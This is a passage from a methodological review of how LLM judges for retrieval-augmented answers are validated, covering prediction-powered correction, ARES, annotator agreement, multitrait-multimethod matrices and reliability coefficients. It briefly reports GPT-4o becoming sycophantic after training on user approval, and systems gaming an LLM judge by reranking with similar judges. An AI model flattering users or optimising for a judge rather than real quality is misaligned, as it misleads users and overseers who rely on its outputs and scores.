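Thomas and colleagues rank assessors by their distance from the real user. A gold assessor knows the subject and needed the answer. A silver assessor only knows the subject, and a bronze assessor meets neither condition. For the shop, these might be the customer who asked about returning software, the returns clerk, and a stranger paid to rate answers online. An LLM judge is also a third party, so it should be tested like the clerk or the stranger, by how often it agrees with gold assessors. In earlier work that Thomas and colleagues cite, a language model agreed with gold labels more often than third-party human judges did.

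So disagreement between two evaluations does not show which one is wrong. If an LLM judge prefers version A of the shop's system and paid raters prefer version B, the raters are not right merely because they are human. Somebody has to compare both with the customers' judgements. Agreement can mislead too. Thomas and colleagues describe a relevance metric that agrees with users' clicks only because both respond to key terms in a page's title.

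This ranking of assessors suits relevance better than faithfulness. The customer knows whether the answer addressed the question, but usually hasn't seen the five sentences that the retriever supplied. The best judge of faithfulness is someone who reads those sentences carefully. The definition of gold allows for such a judge because it includes experts in the quality being measured.

Real users can also supply the wrong criterion. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as one signal in training and evaluating GPT-4o, and users then found the model sycophantic, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. Thomas and colleagues count the ratings as gold because they came from real users with real needs, but OpenAI wanted to measure something other than approval.

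### Training a judge and correcting it

Gold labels are expensive, so the practical question is how to make a few of them go a long way. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, built judges for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance in three steps:

1. A language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, writes questions and answers from the organisation's own passages. The software discards any question for which the retriever does not return the original passage first.
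2. The software creates bad examples, such as a passage from elsewhere in the same document or an answer that contradicts the passage. It then trains a separate small model, DeBERTa-v3-Large, to tell good from bad for each quality.
3. The three judges score a sample of each system's outputs, and a set of 150 to 300 human labels corrects the averages.

The correction comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It starts with the judge's average score on many unlabelled answers, then adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on a few labelled ones:

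θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Here f is the judge's score, y is the human label, N is the number of unlabelled answers x̃, and n is the number of labelled answers x.

Suppose the shop's judge passes 86% of 5,000 answers as faithful. The clerk reads another 200, chosen at random, and passes 156 of them, or 78%. The judge passes 168 of the same 200, or 84%. The average difference is 0.78 − 0.84 = −0.06, so the corrected estimate is

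0.86 − 0.06 = 0.80

The precision depends mainly on how much the human–judge differences vary:

95% interval = θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's scores / N)

If the judge passed 16 answers that the clerk rejected and rejected 4 that the clerk passed, the combined estimate is 0.80 ± 0.044. Without the judge, the clerk's labels would give 0.78 ± 0.057, and the clerk would have to read about 340 answers to match the combined estimate's precision.

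This calculation does not require the judge to measure faithfulness. A judge that responded only to spelling would still give an unbiased estimate, though probably an imprecise one. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies this reasoning to search results. It accepts that judges are biased and corrects the bias statistically instead of trying to build better judges.

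A bad judge can make the interval wider than the one from labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives the judge a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. The weight falls towards 0 when the judge adds no useful information. The method can still perform poorly with very few labels, so the paper's software requires at least 15.

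### What the correction achieved in ARES

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested ARES on mock systems, which they made by mixing good examples with mismatched passages or answers. They built nine systems from each of six datasets, with known success rates between 70% and 90%. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched the systems' true order, averaged over the six datasets. The measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

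| Method | Labels | Context relevance | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1,350 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Ragas with GPT-3.5 | None | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 judge, corrected | 300 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| ARES judges, uncorrected | None for correction | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| ARES judges, corrected | 300 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The correction improved the ranking, and ARES did better with 300 labels than the labels-only method did with 1,350. But mismatched passages are probably easier to detect than the faults of a real system, and these datasets had no faithfulness labels.

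For faithfulness, Saad-Falcon and colleagues used human-labelled answers from two other datasets, with 200 labels for each correction. ARES estimated that 47.8% of the answers in the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations were faithful, and the true figure was 45.8%. For news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it estimated 83.5%, and the true figure was 85.9%. These are good estimates, but using the 200 labels alone, without a judge, would typically have given estimates about as close.

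The judge's individual verdicts were much less accurate than its corrected averages. It classified 62.5% of the conversation answers and 84.0% of the news answers correctly. Calling every news answer faithful would have been right 85.9% of the time. A team could use such a judge to track its overall rate of faithful answers, but not to find the answers that need fixing.

The guarantee also requires, in the basic method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same population and that nobody used the labelled ones to build the judge. ARES relaxes both conditions by sharing one labelled set across all the systems it compares and using that set to decide when to stop training the judges. Using the set to stop training may matter little, but sharing it across systems is a serious problem if the judge makes different errors on different systems.

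### When the human labels are unreliable

Any fault in the labels carries over to an average corrected with them. A case from the Danish National Encyclopedia, which answers readers' questions from about 240,000 articles, shows the risk. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had three annotators score 100 answers from 1 to 5 and compared their average ratings with the scores of an LLM judge, Qwen3-32B.

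| Quality | Agreement among annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | Rank correlation of judge with average rating | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.01 | 0.59 | 4.78 |
| Answer relevance | 0.50 | 0.78 | 4.18 |
| Retrieval quality | 0.60 | 0.77 | 4.21 |

For faithfulness, the judge seems to agree with the people much better than they agree with one another. Part of the explanation is a ceiling effect, the bunching of scores at the top of a scale. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among annotators with the amount expected by chance:

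α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

When nearly every rating is a 5, annotators would rarely disagree by chance, so a few mismatches are enough to bring alpha to zero. Suppose two annotators each give 96 of 100 answers a 5 and the rest a 4, but choose different answers for their 4s. They agree on 92 answers, yet alpha is about −0.04.

The two annotators in the example agreed that most answers were very faithful, but an alpha of 0.01 means they hardly agreed on which answers were less faithful. If they had given their 4s to the same four answers, alpha would have been 1. Hussain and Nielbo are therefore only partly right to conclude that the low alpha is an artefact of bunched scores and does not reflect genuine disagreement.

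Random disagreement can't explain both the low alpha and the 0.59 correlation either. If each person's ratings were almost pure noise, their average would be too, and no judge's scores could correlate with it at 0.59. One possibility is that a single annotator gave most of the lower ratings. Alpha would then be close to zero, but the average would largely follow that person's ratings, and the judge might happen to apply similar standards.

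Defenders can reply that the labels still support some uses of the judge. Its average faithfulness score was 4.82, close to the human 4.78, so either score leads to the same conclusion about whether the system is generally faithful. The labels are much weaker evidence that the judge can pick out unfaithful answers. A better test of that would include more answers with known faults.

Perfect labels are unrealistic. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which people judging near-identical documents for the same information need agreed with their own earlier judgements only 76–85% of the time. They recommend measuring such errors and using several evaluations that differ as much as possible, so that an improvement on most of them is more likely to be real.

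But labels can also be consistent and still measure something other than the intended quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers use SummEval, where the experts' ratings of different qualities also overlap. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. In later work, LLM judges scored one summary at a time or compared two, on scales that included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and one prompt did not define fluency. When researchers correlate the two sets of scores, they are therefore comparing results from different tasks, even though the quality being scored has the same name.

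### Too few kinds of evidence

Researchers often treat agreement with people as all the validation a measure needs. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched leading journals for papers published between 2022 and late 2025 that used language models to measure social concepts such as sentiment. They found 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks. In 39 of the tasks, the researchers compared the model's output with an accepted measure of the same concept, usually human labels. The researchers reported no validation for 8 tasks, and only one kind of validation evidence for 28 of the other 42.

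Even the comparisons with labels were often weak. In one case, researchers labelled 50 of 68,000 posts. In 29 tasks, researchers referred to the concept by a word or short phrase without defining it. Desai and colleagues warn that relying on agreement alone can carry old mistakes in defining and measuring a concept into new systems.

These tasks mostly involved labelling text for social science, and none of the figures describes RAG metrics directly. Chehbouni and colleagues make a similar criticism of LLM judges in general, arguing that early studies validated them mainly by correlating their scores with human ratings, without asking which aspect of human judgement the scores tracked.

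A shop that uses the judge's score only to predict the clerk's decisions can reasonably treat agreement with those decisions as sufficient evidence, without further checks on what the score means. Agreement is not enough once an engineer uses the score to diagnose a fault, because a judge that tracks only general quality can also match people's faithfulness ratings.

Different uses can also call for different measures of agreement. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft check whether an evaluation picks the better of two results if they want to use it for experiments, and whether its individual verdicts are accurate if they want to use it for debugging a system.

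### When developers build systems around the judge

A metric's agreement with people on past systems may not hold for new ones. The 2024 TREC RAG track compared human relevance judgements with those of UMBRELA, an LLM judge. The two sets of judgements produced similar rankings of the retrieval systems (τ = 0.89), and a study of the results concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judgements.

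Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, showed how a team could exploit such a judge. The team pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them for relevance, then had a language model compare the best ones in pairs. The submission ranked fifth under UMBRELA's judgements but 28th under human judgements. The team did not use UMBRELA, and its grading prompt came from earlier research, so keeping a judge's exact prompt secret would not have prevented the problem.

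Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to rerank its results. Among the top 60 systems, τ fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five, it was −0.40, so UMBRELA and the people tended to rank the best systems in opposite orders. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human labels.

Reranking also consistently improved the systems according to the human judgements. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to add the judge to the system, even though this makes it much less useful for evaluation. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, add that developers can inflate scores unintentionally by building with prompts or models that resemble the judge's. They recommend blind evaluation and a variety of methods.

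*DoGMaTiQ* (2026) relies on a judge from a different model family as a safeguard. This probably helps, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Thomas and colleagues reply that a difference between human and automatic rankings does not show that the automatic ranking is wrong. This is somewhat convincing for the gap between fifth and 28th place, since people judged only 27 queries and the published results had no error bars. It is less convincing for the simulation, because a system that sorts its results by a judge's labels must score close to the maximum on those labels, however good or bad the human judgements are. Thomas and colleagues accept the underlying point, writing that an evaluation must predict users' experience better than the system does.

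Collecting fresh labels is a better defence. Suppose the shop now has the model rewrite each answer until the judge passes it, and the judge's average rises from 0.86 to 0.95. The old correction of −0.06 would give an estimate of 0.89. But if the clerk reads 200 new answers and passes 79% of them while the judge passes 95%, the new correction is −0.16 and the estimate is 0.79, slightly below the original 0.80. Prediction-powered inference still works because the clerk labelled answers from the new system.

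Some methods aim to avoid this relabelling. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction that stays unbiased when the labelled answers differ from the new ones, under what it calls a mild and realistic assumption about the judge. Any such assumption must limit how much the judge's errors can change between the two sets. That may be reasonable when customers start asking about different products, but it is much less so when the system selects answers for passing the judge, because a growing share of the remaining answers are ones the judge gets wrong. In that case the clerk has to read a new sample after each major change, and a correlation published for older systems cannot replace it.

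## Do correlations between metrics show separate constructs?

A team that runs several metrics can use the correlations between their scores as evidence of whether they measure different qualities, without the slow work of reading and labeling more answers. If faithfulness and answer relevance scores correlate at 0.95, a developer gains little by tracking both. A correlation of 0.10 is harder to interpret, because the scores may measure different qualities or one of them may be mostly noise. Campbell and Fiske addressed this by putting several correlations in one table, so that each could be judged against the others.

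### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

They called this table a multitrait-multimethod matrix. A trait is a property such as faithfulness, and a method is a way of measuring it, such as a particular judge. Suppose judges A and B each score a thousand of the shop's answers for faithfulness and answer relevance. With invented figures, the matrix might look like this:

| | Faithfulness, A | Relevance, A | Faithfulness, B | Relevance, B |
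|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, A | (0.90) | | | |
| Relevance, A | 0.44 | (0.90) | | |
| Faithfulness, B | 0.64 | 0.24 | (0.90) | |
| Relevance, B | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.44 | (0.90) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities. The values of 0.64 compare the same trait across judges, and those of 0.44 compare different traits scored by one judge. The values of 0.24 compare scores that share neither trait nor judge. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

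1. The same-trait correlations (0.64) should be clearly above zero and reasonably large.
2. They should exceed the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method (0.24).
3. They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by one method (0.44).
4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar for every method and pair of methods. Testing this takes at least three traits.

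The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the others concern discriminant validity. The example meets the first three but contains some method variance. Faithfulness and relevance correlate at 0.24 when different judges score them and at 0.44 when the same judge scores both, so sharing a judge adds 0.20 to the correlation.

Some measures fail the first check because they correlate only weakly with other measures of the same trait. Tripathi, Arora and Chakrabarti (2025), in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes*, compared two ways of assessing physical strain in 46 people doing assembly work, one based on the whole job and the other on selected tasks. Correlations between the two approaches for the same trait were only 0.149 to 0.243, so they can hardly have been measuring the same strain.

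More often, the methods agree and the failures come from comparisons between traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three criteria to six personality facets of simulated users, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging the open-ended answers. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first criterion, 79% the second and 71% the third, and only 68% met all three. Reporting only agreement between methods would have hidden nearly all of these failures. On two further datasets, respectfulness passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, two similar facets, did worst.

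### Noise, ratios and factors

Random error lowers correlations, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If two qualities correlate at 0.80 and their scores have reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.40, the observed correlation is 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.48. Much of the apparent separation comes from noise in the second score, but a developer might take it as evidence that the qualities are fairly separate. The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If one judge misreads a passage and therefore marks down both faithfulness and relevance, the shared error raises the observed correlation instead.

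The formula for the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which Feuer and colleagues used on chat answers, is

HTMT = r̄₁₂ / √(r̄₁₁ × r̄₂₂)

Here r̄₁₂ is the average correlation between measures of different traits, and r̄₁₁ and r̄₂₂ are the average correlations between different measures of the same trait. In the shop's matrix, using only correlations across judges, the ratio is 0.24 / √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.375, well below the usual limit of 0.85.

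A confirmatory factor model tries to separate the sources of variation directly. The researcher specifies in advance which factors influence which scores, then checks how well the model reproduces the correlations. With method factors, the score for trait t from method m is

xₜₘ = λₜₘTₜ + γₜₘMₘ + eₜₘ

where T is the trait, M is the method's own influence, λ and γ are weights, and e is whatever remains. In the example, let every λ be 0.8, every γ² be 0.20, and the two traits correlate at 0.375. Then two judges' scores for one trait correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and their scores for different traits at 0.64 × 0.375 = 0.24. One judge's scores for different traits correlate at 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44. The model reproduces the whole matrix and attributes 64% of each score's variance to the trait and 20% to the judge.

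This works neatly only because the example gives every score the same weights. Without that assumption, a matrix with two traits and two methods has six correlations but ten unknowns, so researchers generally need at least three traits and three methods. Even then, such models often produce impossible results, such as negative variances.

A more serious problem is that the model's estimate of trait variance includes anything the methods have in common. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) shows this algebraically for a related model. If a second influence affects the judges and the reference scores equally, a model with one common factor fits just as well but gives the trait a larger variance. Such influences are plausible. Chen and colleagues trained models that could use only the surface form of a text, and these reproduced 55–67% of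 the labels in five public datasets, compared with about half for guessing between two options. Two judges that both respond to surface form would therefore agree partly because of it, and that agreement would look like validity in the matrix.

### MetricEval: summaries, experts and GPT-4

In *Evaluation Metrics*, an early application of the matrix to automatic scores, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined it with factor analysis and reliability estimates in a framework called MetricEval. They tested the framework on 1,700 SummEval summaries, 100 from each of 17 systems, which three experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For the matrix, they averaged each system's scores and used Kendall's τ to measure how similarly two sets of scores ranked the systems.

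Xiao and colleagues first treated each expert as a measurement method. Each expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as strongly as different experts' ratings of coherence did (0.69 to 0.81). The researchers suggest that the experts may have been rating one underlying characteristic under two names.

Their matrix also contains clear failures of the second criterion. Expert 1's coherence ratings correlated more strongly with Expert 3's relevance ratings (0.72) than with Expert 3's coherence ratings (0.69). Similarly, Expert 1's fluency ratings correlated more strongly with Expert 2's relevance ratings (0.74) than with Expert 2's fluency ratings (0.53).

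The average correlation between coherence and relevance was 0.67 when one expert rated both and 0.65 when different experts did, so individual experts' general impressions don't explain the overlap. Either the systems that selected content well also wrote coherently, or the experts shared an understanding of the task that didn't clearly separate the two qualities.

A four-factor confirmatory model fitted the experts' ratings of individual summaries well, but the estimated correlation between the coherence and relevance factors was 0.86, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the other pairs. A good fit therefore doesn't mean that the factors are clearly distinct.

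For an LLM judge, Xiao and colleagues used G-Eval, a method that prompts a model to score one quality at a time. With GPT-4 as the judge, its scores correlated with the experts' as follows:

| GPT-4 score | Experts' coherence | Experts' consistency | Experts' fluency | Experts' relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
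| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

GPT-4's coherence score correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings but at 0.75 with their fluency and relevance ratings, so it fails the second criterion. Its fluency score fails too. Its relevance score passes, because its 0.76 correlation with the experts' relevance ratings is the highest value in its row and column. But relevance fails the third criterion, because GPT-4's own relevance and coherence scores correlated at 0.90.

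Consistency, which is equivalent to faithfulness, does best, with a correlation of 0.72. This is higher than every other value in its row and column, and slightly higher than the correlations between GPT-4's consistency scores and its scores for the other qualities, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.71. On this evidence, faithfulness was the only one of GPT-4's four scores that measured something distinct.

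The reliabilities for the experts and GPT-4 were all 0.96 or higher, so random error across articles explains little of this. The small number of systems is a bigger concern. Seventeen systems form 136 pairs, and the difference between 0.65 and 0.75 corresponds to about seven pairs that the two sets of scores order differently. A few other systems could have reversed the result for coherence. The judge is also a 2023 model, and nobody could expect it to separate coherence from relevance more clearly than the ratings used to test it.

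Xiao and colleagues preferred SummaQA for measuring consistency, even though it agreed with the experts slightly less than GPT-4 did. SummaQA checks how well a question-answering model can fill in blanks using the summary, and it responded only to consistency. GPT-4 is the better choice for predicting the experts' ratings, but SummaQA may be better for detecting whether consistency has changed.

### CCRS: six systems and a Llama judge

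The most detailed correlations for grounded answers come from Muhamed (2025), in *CCRS*. Muhamed combined two retrievers with three small generators (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3.2-3B) and ran the six resulting systems on 4,719 biomedical questions from a dataset called BioASQ. Llama-3-70B then marked each answer from 0 to 100 on five qualities, each with its own prompt:

- Contextual coherence is whether the answer follows from the context and does not contradict it.
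- Question relevance is whether the answer addresses the question.
- Information density is the balance between brevity and detail.
- Answer correctness is factual agreement with a reference answer.
- Information recall is the share of the reference answer's essential information that the answer contains.

For comparison, Muhamed ran RAGChecker's faithfulness, precision and recall metrics, using the same Llama model to extract the claims. Muhamed calculated the correlations across questions within each system and then averaged them, so quality differences between systems could not inflate the results.

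| Pair of scores | Same trait? | Same method? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual coherence and RAGChecker faithfulness | Roughly | No | 0.304 |
| Question relevance and RAGChecker faithfulness | No | No | 0.463 |
| Contextual coherence and question relevance | No | Yes | About 0.26 |
| Answer correctness and RAGChecker precision | Roughly | No | 0.366 |
| Information recall and RAGChecker recall | Yes | No | 0.504 |
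| Answer correctness and RAGChecker recall | No | No | 0.518 |
| Answer correctness and information recall | No | Yes | 0.756 |

Of the five, contextual coherence most closely matches faithfulness. If the two are the same trait, they fail the second criterion, because RAGChecker faithfulness correlates less with coherence (0.304) than with question relevance (0.463). With thousands of questions per system, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The judge's general impression of an answer is not a good explanation either, because it should have raised the correlation between coherence and question relevance, which the same judge scored, and that correlation is the lowest in the table.

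The correlation of 0.756 between correctness and recall comes from one judge scoring two different traits. Muhamed describes it as strong convergent validity, but Campbell and Fiske use that term for agreement between different methods measuring the same trait. Those same-trait correlations should be higher than 0.756, but they are 0.504 for recall and 0.366 for correctness. Correctness also correlates better with RAGChecker's recall than with its precision.

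The wording of the correctness prompt may be partly responsible. It describes a perfect answer as "semantically equivalent to the ground truth", and an answer that omits half of the reference is not equivalent to it. An omission could therefore lower both the correctness and recall scores, even if the judge followed its instructions exactly.

### Other explanations for the CCRS correlations

Contextual coherence and faithfulness may be different traits. The store manager claim in the shop's answer doesn't contradict the context, so a judge could reasonably give the answer a high mark for coherence, while RAGChecker would give it 3/4 for faithfulness. If the definitions differ this much, the correlation of 0.304 shows that two metrics with similar purposes measure different things, but it provides little evidence about whether either is valid.

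Bunched scores also distort the correlations. Between 65% and 85% of each system's answers got full marks for question relevance, and 65–74% got full marks for RAGChecker faithfulness. Coherence scores for Mistral-7B with keyword retrieval had a median of 95, but the 186 answers that scored 0, 4% of the total, account for about 70% of the variance. The correlation between coherence and any other metric for this system therefore depends heavily on how that metric scored those 186 answers.

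Coherence and recall correlated more strongly for the four Llama systems (0.46 to 0.53) than for the two Mistral systems (0.34 and 0.38). Muhamed suggests that the two qualities may be more tightly coupled in Llama models, but the difference could also come from the spread of the scores. The variance of the coherence scores was about 424 for the Mistral systems and 1,298 to 1,528 for the Llama systems, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation even if the underlying relation is the same.

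The correctness score has a separate problem, probably a mistake in units. Its formula gives 70% of the weight to an exact match with the reference answer and 30% to the judge's mark. With both on a scale of 0 to 100, an answer should score either at most 30 or at least 70, yet the highest score for every system was 30.7. That equals 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100, so the code most likely recorded an exact match as 1 point instead of 100. Muhamed attributes the low scores partly to the weight on exact matches and partly to the difficulty of biomedical questions. If the units were wrong, correctness was almost entirely the judge's mark multiplied by 0.3. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change correlations, so the 0.756 would in effect be a correlation between two marks from the same judge.

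Llama-3-70B also extracted the claims for RAGChecker, so the two methods were not fully independent, and the same error on an unusual answer could have affected both. Shared errors would tend to raise the correlations between methods, which makes the low correlation of 0.304 more striking. But the study had no human labels, which Muhamed calls a significant limitation. Without them, nobody can tell whether coherence or RAGChecker faithfulness better measures support from the context.

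### Strong and weak systems in one sample

The same CCRS scores look far less distinct when averaged by system. The six systems rank in the same order on contextual coherence, question relevance and information density. Across the six averages, coherence and question relevance correlate at 0.88, compared with about 0.26 among answers from the same system.

Both figures can be right, because one measures correlation across systems and the other across individual answers from a single system. The second score would add little for a team choosing between the six systems, since the system that did best on one score also did best on the other, but it could still help a team looking for faulty answers from a single system. MetricEval correlates averages for 17 summarisation systems, so its results may make the judge's scores look less distinct than they would on individual summaries from one system.

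If researchers pool individual answers from several systems, they get a mixture of the two:

pooled covariance = average covariance within systems + covariance of the system averages

Pooling answers from different systems can make two metrics correlate even if they are unrelated within each system. Suppose both metrics have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each system, and a strong system averages 0.9 on both while a weak one averages 0.5 on both. The within-system covariance is 0 and the covariance of the averages is 0.04. Each metric's total variance is 0.04 within systems plus 0.04 between them, or 0.08, so the pooled correlation is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.50. In CCRS, pooling would raise the correlation between coherence and question relevance only slightly, to about 0.29, because scores vary much less between systems than within them.

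Larger differences between models raise the correlations between their scores more. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and their scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. When Kearns statistically removed the effect of model size, the average fell to 0.48, so part of what looked like general ability was an effect of size. Much of the correlation remained, but parameter count is a crude measure of a model's strength, explaining between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

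In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns proposed a model that included size and used a logistic curve to relate ability to task scores, which bunch near the top and bottom of the scale. In this model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Using the logistic curve without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The dominant factor in the standard model therefore seems to have come largely from treating bounded scores as if they rose in a straight line with ability.

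These data covered models and benchmarks rather than answers and RAG metrics, but the same two problems can arise with faithfulness scores, which can't exceed 1 and often cluster there. A researcher who pools answers from a tiny model and a frontier model, then fits a standard factor model, could easily find one general factor even if the metrics measure separate faults.

### Reliability coefficients that describe the test set

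Correcting for attenuation requires reliabilities, and some common coefficients mislead when the scorer is an LLM judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined one called KR-20, which applies to checklists of yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of answers that pass item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that pass one item tend to pass the others. The formula has no term for the judge or the correct verdicts.

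Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which items each one contained. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge was wrong about 4.72% of the items. Its verdicts gave a KR-20 reliability of 0.5223 and the correct verdicts gave 0.5231, so a perfect judge would have appeared about as reliable as this one.

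In simulations that held the error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when they ranged from very poor to very good. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% and the spread in quality also increased, KR-20 barely changed, from 0.451 to 0.457.

Correcting a correlation with a reliability coefficient from another test set could therefore give very different results, depending on the coefficient. Suppose two of the shop's scores correlate at 0.30. If the developer uses a reliability of 0.68 for both scores, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / 0.68 = 0.44, and the scores look fairly distinct. With a reliability of 0.32, which Zhu also obtained at the same error rate, the corrected correlation is 0.94, and the scores look nearly identical.

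Repeated mistakes can make a judge look more reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a KR-20 of 0.52, but it would have been about 0.47 if the judge's errors had been independent rather than clustered in particular questions and answers. Zhu recommends reporting error rates against correct labels instead. This judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present, so developers can expect inflated scores. The error rates are probably worse for realistic answers, since Zhu's answers repeated the checklist sentences word for word.

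Testing a judge with several prompts reveals more about it than KR-20 does. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats different wordings of a prompt as repeated measurements of the same quality, which shows how much a judge's marks depend on the wording. It also treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that the reliability coefficient still depends on how much the sampled answers differ in quality.

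Agreement coefficients have the same weakness. *ragR* (2026), a version of the Ragas metrics for the programming language R, matched two annotators' answer relevance ratings exactly for 80–90% of answers in three experiments. In two of those experiments, the annotators rated every answer fully relevant, so weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was automatically 0.

Judges agree more when the sample includes obviously bad answers. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das et al., 2026) had Phi-4, Gemma-3-27B and Yi-1.5-34B score 10,000 pairings of Reddit questions and answers for relevance and faithfulness to the discussion. In half of the pairings, the answer belonged to a different question. Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.85, but unrelated answers are easy to spot. *MÖVE* (2026) found an alpha of only 0.51 for faithfulness when GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 judged real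 outputs on German public-sector tasks. The tasks and judges also differ between the two studies, so the spread in quality probably explains only part of the gap.

### The matrix that is still missing

No one appears to have published a matrix in which several judges score several qualities of the same grounded answers, with all the correlations that Campbell and Fiske's criteria require. Some studies come close. *Little Brains, Big Feats*, for example, had several LLM judges score four qualities, but it compared the judges one quality at a time. It then selected GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7 partly because they agreed with the consensus of all the judges, so their very high agreement (an intraclass correlation of 0.96) is unsurprising. The same scores could be used to fill a matrix without further judging.

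Krishnappa and colleagues used three judges and two qualities, but the models they tested never saw the Reddit discussions, so the answers weren't grounded. The mismatched pairings would also make relevance and faithfulness correlate strongly, because an answer to another question fails on both. In Brabant's comparison of RAG metrics, human evaluators gave a single grade for factuality and relevance. Their grades correlated at 0.85, which is good agreement, but a combined grade can't show whether a faithfulness metric correlates more strongly with faithfulness than with relevance.

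A useful matrix would need at least three qualities and three methods. The obvious qualities are faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance. Each method has to measure all three, which rules out an ordinary entailment checker. Trained human raters, an LLM judge and a set of small classifiers like those in ARES would work. A second LLM judge from another company would be a valuable fourth method. If the two LLM judges agreed much more with each other than with the human raters, part of their agreement would probably come from shared biases.

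*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes using paraphrases, other languages and assigned personas as the methods in a matrix for evaluating language models. This is an easy way to test whether scores depend on the prompt, but a weaker way to validate a judge, because any bias that persists across prompts would count as part of the trait.

Measuring three qualities with three methods gives nine scores and 36 correlations. Nine compare the same quality across methods, nine compare different qualities within a method, and 18 compare scores that share neither. To make these comparable, every method should use the same written definitions, and the judges should score each quality in a separate call. Each question also needs several contexts of varying relevance, because context relevance can't vary if every system receives the same passages. The sample should include many subtly faulty answers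 and few absurd ones.

Researchers should calculate the correlations within each system, preferably after removing differences in question difficulty. They should also score the same answers again, so that any correction for attenuation uses reliabilities estimated from that sample.

Such a matrix could separate the habits of individual judges from real overlap between the qualities. If good answers really are good in several ways, correlations between different qualities should stay high even when people score one quality and a classifier scores the other. If the metrics measure separate faults, the same-quality correlations should be the highest in all three groups, even for faithfulness and answer relevance, which both depend on the same text.

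## Do the scores match human error labels?

Agreement among automatic scores can't show that any of them is right, so researchers also compare the scores with people's judgements of the same answers. Some annotators check whether the context supports the answer, while others grade the answer as a whole. An answer based on an outdated page would pass the first check but deserve a poor grade. Whether a score predicts faithfulness errors is therefore a separate question from whether it predicts overall quality, and the two questions have different answers.

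### Faithfulness scores and the overall grade

Brabant tested metrics on a system that the telecoms company Orange was developing to answer questions in French about its business documents. The retriever passed five passages to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers. Employees had prepared 96 questions with reference answers and marked the text needed to answer them. The documents didn't contain answers to 15 of the questions, so the correct response to those was that the system didn't know.

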